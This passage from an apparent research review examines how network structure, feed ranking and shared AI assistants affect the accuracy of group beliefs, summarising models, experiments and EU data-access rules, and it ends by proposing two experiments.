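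The learning gap becomes important when people within each group share a reason for their beliefs, such as reading the same newspaper, and that reason differs between groups. But in that case, perfect pooling may not give the most accurate answer. If the majority averages 60 because its newspaper made a mistake, the truth may be closer to the minority's 90 than to the pooled estimate of 70. The learning gap measures how evenly the group combines its members' beliefs, which reflects accuracy only if their errors cancel out.

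Slow updating is also an advantage only if no new evidence arrives. In the model, all the information arrives at the start and conversation can only distort it, so the oldest data are the best. If a decisive study appeared later, an AI with ρ = 0.984 would need about 43 rounds to move halfway to what people had learned from it.

### New evidence and too much trust

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct a group's false belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and also consult an AI that learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they told it earlier. The AI likewise treats what people tell it as independent evidence, although it partly reflects the AI's earlier answers. They therefore count the same evidence repeatedly, giving it more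 weight each time.

Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means full trust. With N − 1 people and one AI, Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1. Above that threshold, everyone becomes certain of a value that is not exactly right. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction crosses the threshold. They add that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, so large populations don't automatically cross it.

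The error may still be small. If both kinds of trust are 0.11, confidence within the loop grows by about 10% per step, and each step's measurements count about 9% less than those from the step before. Evidence from step 50 has less than a hundredth of the weight of evidence from the start. Even so, 100 people take so many measurements in the early steps that the final belief is about as accurate as the average of 2,000 measurements. The group's main problem is that it has become certain and can no longer learn, which would be harmful if the early evidence was biased or the quantity changed.

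Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people using a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. In each round, an "authority" run on the same model summarised everyone's beliefs about a contested topic, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their views. On all four topics, their beliefs converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to 0.9. Averaging with equal weights would have left it near the middle, so the language model must have caused the shift. The topics were matters of opinion and no new evidence arrived, so the simulation doesn't test accuracy.

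### When the AI brings outside evidence

The AI aggregator can only redistribute what people already believe. If even a small part of each update came from an outside source with a fixed answer, that source would eventually have all the influence, whatever the training weights. The group's accuracy would then depend entirely on that source.

The best argument for a central AI is that it can correct an error most of a group shares. Most of the students in Zurich greatly underestimated the number of assaults in Switzerland. No arrangement of links between them could have corrected this, but an AI that looked up the statistics could have, and it could also have told them why the figure was right.

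*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides evidence that such reasons matter. US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

| Condition | Average fall in belief |
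|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Standard conversation with evidence | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| *Second experiment* | |
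| Standard conversation with evidence | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message with no conversation | 11.8 points |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 points |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but saying so without evidence did little. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points between conditions, so it may have missed smaller effects from the other changes.

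These results fit poorly with a fixed rate of reliance, because how much people rely on an AI depends on what it tells them. If we treat the AI's answer as a belief of 0, participants gave that answer about 14% of the weight in the first experiment's standard conversation and about 5% when the AI offered no evidence. Trust in AI also mattered, but when Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments, belief still fell by 10.7 points relative to control groups even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

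The AI also reduced belief among people whose friends shared it. In the quarter of participants whose friends and family most supported their belief, it fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. An AI may therefore still be able to change people's minds when a recommender surrounds them with others who agree. However, participants gave their second rating immediately after the conversation, before their friends could influence them again. Under the averaging rule, friends who hadn't talked to the AI would gradually pull participants back toward their original belief.

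Most participants also kept their belief. In the second experiment's standard conversation, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it.

The experiments show that an AI can move people towards the truth when it argues for the right side. They don't test whether it can work out which side is right, because the researchers told it to argue against whatever theory the participant named. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracies are real, and an AI with the same instructions might talk people out of believing in those too. To test the best case for central AI, researchers would need to let the system reach its own conclusions on questions with known answers, including some that most people get right and some that most get wrong.

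Studies need to measure both knowledge and confidence, because a feedback loop like Qiu and colleagues' can raise confidence without adding knowledge. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly varied the language model, the use of personal data and the rhetorical strategy, then measured how participants' attitudes to political issues changed, which isn't enough to show whether they gained knowledge. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) comes closer by measuring political knowledge and confidence before and after chatbot conversations in the US and India.

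Warning people before they talk to an AI can also change how much they rely on it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a warning before talking to a language model that tried to change their views, and the warning helped protect them from persuasion. Such warnings could also make people slower to accept correct answers, so their value depends on whether people become more selective or just more distrustful.

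Over time, people who rely on AI may also stop gathering evidence themselves. A separate 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describes how this could lead to "knowledge collapse". A person's effort to learn something usually also adds a little to public knowledge. If AI replaces that effort without adding anything itself, public knowledge shrinks, and a more accurate AI can leave people worse off. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and points out that the result depends on how much people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. An AI that ran experiments and published the results could replenish public knowledge.

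### Testing the feedback loop

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, also model an AI that retrains on what people believe, but they ask whether errors grow or die out. People pass errors to each other, take in others from the AI, and catch some through checking. Before any filtering of the AI's output, their equations imply that errors die out if

(share of errors that survive checking) × ((1 − m) × k + m) < 1

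where m is the share of people's information that comes from AI and k is how much an error grows as it passes between people. If m is one half and k is 1.3, people have to catch more than 13% of errors each round. The AI's updating speed affects how quickly errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, speed matters because it decides how much of the group's original information survives.

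Hodel and West (2025) ran part of this loop with real language models in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They compared one model with groups of 2, 4 and 16. They started with identical copies of a small model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, and divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among them. After training, each model wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models for the next round of training, and repeated this ten times.

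The study measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text it hasn't seen. A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it quickly got worse, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. A group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The best group size rose with the number of rounds, and with larger models it reached 16 by the tenth round.

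Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped, particularly when there was only one model. This narrowed the differences between the groups, but having several models was still an advantage in the long run. The result somewhat supports keeping several AI systems in use. It doesn't directly support local aggregators, because Hodel and West divided the text at random and no model specialised in a topic. The experiment also involved no people, and predicting Wikipedia's wording is only loosely related to giving true answers.

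Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with GPT models through one website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in a tree of related ideas. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

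If newer models feed users' earlier ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with data. When the most active 1% of users were followed individually, the estimates also pointed downwards on all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

The long-run trends were mixed. Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, although the diversity of all concepts fell in the GPT-3.5-turbo group. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of the models' versatility. Users may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt this explains such a large difference in value-related concepts.

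They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why diversity fell after the version changes. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for even if it has learned nothing from their earlier conversations. The data also don't show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate. Diversity would fall if users settled on a shared mistake, but also if they replaced various false ideas with the same true one.

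## Which network properties changed, and how to measure the effect

The nine cases changed different properties of a network and judged the results in different ways.

| Case | Property altered | Kind of task | Outcome measured | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with two drugs | Density | Choosing by trial | Share of runs that settled on the better drug | Fewer links helped on hard problems but slowed agreement |
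| Groups estimating a quantity | Centralisation | Pooling estimates | Error of the group's average | A central member chosen by chance made large errors likelier |
| Forecasting groups with changing links | Centralisation, speed of feedback | Estimating and forecasting | Collective and individual error | Quick scores helped people choose good sources, but automatic rewiring made no clear difference |
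| Popularity counts | Centralisation, diversity | Choosing in sequence | Inequality and unpredictability | Both rose, among people and language models |
| People recommenders | Clustering, homophily | Mostly forming opinions | Echo chambers and polarisation | Depended on the starting network and on whom people unfollowed |
| Five ways of ranking a feed | Homophily, centralisation | Forecasts and opinions | Error and consensus | Total engagement did best on accuracy, on weak evidence |
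| Platform algorithms switched on or off | Homophily, mix of sources | Following the news, forming opinions | Knowledge and attitudes | Mostly little change, with some shifts when X's algorithm was switched on |
| Scientists with an AI adviser | Diversity, centralisation | Searching among methods | Average payoff | Diversity always fell, but payoffs could rise on separable problems |
| One AI for everyone | Centralisation, speed of feedback | Pooling estimates | Learning gap | Depended on training weights, with fast updating riskier |

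Limiting communication helped mainly when people still had to gather evidence or find new options. When they only had to pool what they knew, the distribution of influence mattered more than the number of links.

Fast feedback helped when people saw scores on finished questions, because they learned whom to trust. But quickly showing people what others currently chose or believed could amplify an early lead or a majority's mistake.

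Most of the changes affected more than one property. The AI adviser, for example, concentrated attention and reduced diversity. Researchers therefore have to measure what a change did to the network rather than infer it from the algorithm's name. None of the nine cases followed real groups for months on questions with known answers while also recording who influenced whom.

### What a feed shows and what contacts think

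Researchers can build the exposure network from a platform's logs, which record what it served to each user, or from captured feeds. Those without logs can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that captures their feeds, as in the X experiment. But *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to this method, warns that an extension can't easily capture a user's full inventory, which is all the posts the platform could have shown. Without that inventory, researchers know which posts reached the user but not which ones the ranking left out.

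Even a neutral feed can give people a false picture of opinion, because popular accounts appear among so many people's contacts. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015) describes how this can make a rare behaviour look common to most people. In the star network of 100 people, if only the central member expects a recession, the other 99 find that all of their contacts expect one, although 99% of the group does not.

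In Twitter data, *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks* (2019) identified hashtags that appeared several times more popular than they were. The distortion is worse when people who hold a view have many followers and those followers follow few other accounts, because each account then makes up a larger share of what a follower sees. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) cites a finding that sparse connections widen the gap between local and global opinion. A sparse network that protects clinicians from unlucky early results could therefore also mislead them about what most of their colleagues think.

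To measure how much of the distortion comes from the feed, researchers need three numbers for each user. Suppose 10% of all users expect a recession, 20% of Ann's contacts do, and those contacts wrote 50% of the posts in her feed. The total distortion is 40 percentage points, of which 10 come from whom she follows and 30 from how much of her feed each contact fills. If the same contacts wrote 35% of the posts in a chronological feed captured at the same moment, their frequent posting accounts for 15 of those 30 points and the ranking for the other 15.

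The researchers have to survey Ann's contacts to get the second number, because posts show only the views of people who post, and they may differ from those who don't. Asking Ann what she thinks her contacts believe also helps, since she may already take into account that some of them post more than others.

An average over all users can hide large distortions. If half of the users see a view 30 points too often and the other half see it 30 points too rarely, the average distortion is zero. Researchers should also report the average size of the distortion regardless of its direction. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, describes a measure that divides a minority's share of a person's contacts by its share of the population, then averages the result separately for minority and majority members. Ann's contacts would score 2 on this measure.

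In *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024) compared five feeds on a simulated network of about 173,000 users. They gave a random 5%, 15% or 50% of users a trait, which could stand for an opinion, and measured how common it looked in the feeds of 5,599 users. Two feeds that used deep learning to predict likes showed users with the trait too rarely. A random feed and a feed designed to minimise this distortion both kept it small.

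As the simulation went on, however, that rule's feeds became about as unequal as the chronological and deep-learning ones in how often they showed each account. A feed can thus represent opinion fairly while relying on a few accounts, so researchers need to measure distortion and centralisation separately. Because Bartley and colleagues assigned the trait at random, their simulation can't show what happens when popular accounts tend to share a view.

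### From exposure to influence

An account that fills a third of Ann's feed may not affect her beliefs at all, because she might scroll past it or already agree with everything it posts. Even if her beliefs shift in the same direction as its posts, that doesn't show that the account influenced her, because the same news may have caused both shifts.

A better method is to hide some of each source's posts from randomly chosen readers, then compare changes in their beliefs with changes in other readers' beliefs. Researchers can use the results to set realistic weights in the attention table, including the weight people keep on their own opinion. They can then calculate each member's influence weight from the table.

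The *effective number of independent sources* summarises these weights. If s₁ to sₙ are the influence weights, it is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With 100 equal members, each weight is 0.01, the squared weights add up to 0.01, and the effective number is 100. If one source has 30% of the influence and 99 others share the rest equally, the squared weights add up to 0.3² + 99 × (0.7/99)², or about 0.095, and the effective number is about 10.5.

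If the guesses are independent and each has variance v, the variance of the group's estimate is v times the sum of the squared weights, as in the earlier formula for pooling estimates. This equals v divided by the effective number, so the second group's estimate has the same variance as a simple average of 10.5 independent guesses.

Real people's errors are rarely independent, because many people read the same sources. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, the variance of the group's estimate becomes

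v × (r + (1 − r) / effective number)

The table uses guesses with a standard deviation of 20.

| Distribution of influence | Effective number | Typical error, independent guesses | Typical error, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal members | 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| One with 5%, 99 sharing the rest | 86 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| One with 30%, 99 sharing the rest | 10.5 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average guess of even an unlimited number of equally influential members is only as accurate as the average of ten independent guesses. Spreading influence still helps, but much less than the effective number suggests. A study should therefore also estimate this correlation, using members' private answers to many earlier questions.

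Researchers should also calculate the weights for the number of rounds that people actually talk. In the star of 100 people, the eventual consensus is as accurate as the average of 8.5 independent guesses. After a single round, the group's average is only as accurate as about 4, because nearly everyone has moved halfway to the central member's opinion and little of what the others think has reached the rest of the group.

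### Measuring accuracy before and after

To find out whether a group is right, researchers have to ask people questions whose answers will become clear later, because the exposure network and influence weights don't measure accuracy. People have to answer first in private and then again after using the feed or the AI. Forecasts and soon-to-be-published statistics work well, since nobody can look up the result during the study.

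One measure of error isn't enough. Suppose two people give chances of 100% and 40% for an event that later happens, and after talking they both say 65%. Their average absolute error rises from 0.30 to 0.35, but their average squared error falls from 0.18 to about 0.12.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collective error (squared) | 900 | 1,225 |
| Average individual error (squared) | 1,800 | 1,225 |
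| Diversity | 900 | 0 |
| Average individual error (absolute) | 30 | 35 |

The conversation appears to have helped in the second row but done harm in the first and last, so researchers who reported only one of these measures could conclude either. The squared measure improved because it penalises one very bad forecast more than two mediocre ones. The choice of measure also mattered for the polarize rule, whose benefit to forecasters was significant for squared error but not for absolute error. Researchers should name their main measure in advance and report the others next to it. For quantities with a long tail of high guesses, they should also report errors on a log scale.

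A study also needs far more questions than the three forecasts in the ranking experiment, including some that most people get wrong. Otherwise, a system that pushes everyone towards the majority view will look accurate.

### When one person's feed changes another's beliefs

In most platform experiments, a computer assigns each user separately to the new algorithm or the old one. This works if one user's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*. Suppose Ann's new feed shows her a good article and she tells Ben, who still has the old feed. Both become better informed, so comparing them makes the new feed look useless.

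Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, define the quantity that usually matters as the difference in outcomes between giving a change to everyone and giving it to no one. Nobody can observe both in the same network at once, and an ordinary trial can underestimate the difference. Suppose a new feed improves a user's accuracy by 1 point directly, and by up to 4 more in proportion to the share of their contacts who also have it. Giving everyone the feed would raise accuracy by 5 points. In a trial that randomly assigns the feed to half of the users individually, people in both groups have about half of their contacts on the new feed, so the measured difference is only 1 point.

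*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that interference probably biased the effects in the Meta feed experiments towards zero. Interference can also exaggerate effects. In *Network experimentation at scale*, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a delivery app that tests a change meant to make users order faster. If those users take the available drivers, service gets worse for the comparison group, and the change looks better than it is.

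A partial remedy is graph cluster randomisation. Researchers map who interacts with whom, divide the network into clusters with few links between them, and randomly assign each cluster a version that everyone in it receives. In the example above, the measured difference rises from 1 point to 2.8 if 45% of a user's contacts are in their own cluster, and to 4.6 if 90% are. In simulations, Eckles and colleagues found that the method helped most in networks with a lot of clustering and strong effects between people. When either was weak, it helped little.

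A trial on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, shows how much the method of assignment can matter. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same changes to the recommender and the sharing menu in two parallel experiments, one that assigned individuals and one that assigned clusters. The 73,340 clusters covered about 370 million users, averaging about 5,000 people each.

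| Outcome | Increase with individual assignment | Increase with cluster assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| People who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| People who sent a message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The increase in shares measured with individual assignment was thus less than a third of the increase measured with cluster assignment. Even the cluster figure may be too low. Min and colleagues report that 90% of shares stayed within the same experimental group, but this counts only shares between participants in equally sized treatment and control groups. Across the whole platform, 45% of shares stayed within a cluster, and the trial covered 2% of users, so many shares must have gone to people outside it. The trial also measured actions that naturally prompt more of the same. Beliefs may spread less readily, so the trial does not justify multiplying the Meta results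 by three.

Some effects appear only under cluster assignment. Facebook tested a new reply button for Stories, its short-lived posts. A test that assigned the button to individuals measured how viewers changed their replies, but it detected no effect on the people who made the Stories, because each of them had viewers with both buttons. Karrer and colleagues found with cluster assignment that the number of people making Stories each day fell by 0.25%. A change to what people read could similarly affect what others choose to write.

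Randomizing by cluster reduces statistical power because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. If each cluster has m people whose outcomes have a correlation of r, a trial needs about 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many participants as one that randomizes individuals. With clusters of 5,000 and a correlation of only 0.001, it needs about six times as many.

Data from before the trial can recover much of the lost precision. After 28 days, Min and colleagues adjusted their estimate of user retention for behaviour before the trial, which cut its variance by 94% and made the confidence interval a quarter as wide. A study of accuracy could similarly adjust for each group's errors on earlier questions.

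The results also depend on how the clusters are designed. Min and colleagues limited cluster size to keep one huge cluster from dominating a group, while Karrer and colleagues found that very unequal clusters often captured more interactions with a similar loss of precision. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) reduces variance by choosing the division into clusters at random instead of using a fixed one. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), a new way of building clusters around individual members increased the usable sample fivefold at LinkedIn.

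A shared AI that learns from all of its users also connects people who have never interacted, so grouping people into clusters by friendship will not stop interference between clusters. Each cluster needs its own copy of the system, which learns only from that cluster.

Collective error is also a property of a group, so researchers need to compare many groups. The statisticised groups in the ranking experiment don't serve this purpose because their members never influenced each other. Browser extensions are similarly limited because they change the feeds of scattered volunteers and can't switch a whole community to a new algorithm.

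### Access to platform data

Outside researchers have lost some of their best data sources. Twitter (now X) ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to regain access to data from platforms and search engines that about 10% or more of the EU's population use each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), these companies must provide the access and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed rules and lists examples of data that researchers can request, including relationship networks, what individual users saw and reacted to, the data behind personalised recommendations,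 and the results of the platform's own tests. These data include nearly everything needed to reconstruct an exposure network.

The route to non-public data was still untested in autumn 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) records 49 applications by 19 May. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

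Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public debate. They don't have to be based in the EU. They need a separate application for each platform. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, regulators then have 80 working days to check an application and draw up the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes. The Irish regulator handles most of the large platforms.

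In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access to data and allowed it six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August, must also comply with the DSA by January (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Researchers may then be able to request data on what an AI assistant tells its users.

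The law provides access to data that a company already has, but it doesn't oblige the company to run an experiment for outsiders. The company's logs don't contain people's beliefs, so researchers will still need to survey users with their consent and link the answers to the logs. For a controlled test of accuracy, researchers may find it easier to build their own small platform.

### A test of a recommender

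Limiting the reach of the most visible accounts may make a group's average belief more accurate. Researchers could test this hypothesis with 200 groups of 50 people on a discussion site built for the experiment. Members would see only posts from their own group, so groups couldn't affect each other. Everyone would start out following no one, because people can keep following accounts they found through an earlier algorithm after it is no longer in use.

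All groups use the same engagement-based ranking for two weeks as a baseline. The researchers then assign half of the groups to keep this ranking for 12 weeks and the other half to use a version that caps each account at 5% of the group's total exposure. If influence matched exposure, the cap would keep the effective number of sources at 20 or more.

Every week the researchers write 25 forecasting questions and give each group five of them, chosen at random. Over the 12 weeks, each group answers 60 of the 300 questions, all of which resolve within a month of closing. Members give a private probability before they see any posts on a question and another a week later. In both conditions, the site hides a random tenth of posts from each reader so that the researchers can estimate influence.

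The main outcome is the change in squared collective error, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The researchers also report individual error, diversity, absolute error and the effective number of sources. They decide beforehand that 0.01 is the smallest improvement worth having. With 100 groups per condition, they have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01 if the changes have a standard deviation of 0.025 across groups. A pilot would have to confirm that standard deviation.

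The result would count against the hypothesis if the cap raised the effective number of sources but the confidence interval for the improvement in accuracy lay wholly below 0.01. Higher collective error under the cap would be stronger evidence against it, and could mean that engagement had put well-informed people at the centre. If the effective number of sources hardly changed, the cap failed to spread influence and the hypothesis remains untested.

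Groups of 50 can't reproduce the reach of an account with millions of followers, so a positive result would justify a larger trial with whole clusters of users on an existing platform. The researchers would need the platform company's help to run it.

### A test of an AI assistant

A second experiment could test the claim that a shared assistant harms a group's accuracy by learning from its users' current beliefs. It would need 240 groups of 25 people, divided equally among three conditions:

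- The group discusses the questions without an assistant.
- The group also has an assistant that answers from a fixed library of documents.
- The group has the same assistant and library, but before each answer the assistant also reads a summary of what the members currently believe.

Each group in the third condition has its own copy, and the underlying model stays the same throughout. The experiment lasts eight weeks and covers 40 quantities, such as crime figures and energy use, that statistical agencies will publish after it ends. For half of these quantities, most people in a pilot badly misjudged the previous year's figure in the same direction. The library contains the earlier figures but not the ones to be published.

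Members give an estimate and a 90% range for each quantity before any discussion, then again every week for four weeks. After the second week, three randomly chosen members of each group receive a new, reliable piece of evidence. The researchers can then see whether the evidence spreads or the group has already become too certain to respond.

The main outcome is collective error after four weeks, calculated from the logarithms of the estimates. Individual error, diversity and the share of ranges that contain the true figure show whether people became more accurate or only more confident. The learning gap can help explain a change in collective error, but it isn't a substitute for measuring that error, because perfectly pooled estimates may still be wrong.

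If the claim is right, groups will make larger collective errors with the assistant that reads members' beliefs than with the one that doesn't. Smaller errors would count against it. With 80 groups in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.3 standard deviations of the groups' errors on either side of the estimate. An interval centred on zero would therefore rule out a large harm but not a small one.

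The comparison with groups that had no assistant tests a different claim, that a central AI can correct mistakes most people share. If the library-only assistant doesn't reduce collective error on the 20 quantities people tend to misjudge, that counts against the claim, even if it helps on the other 20.
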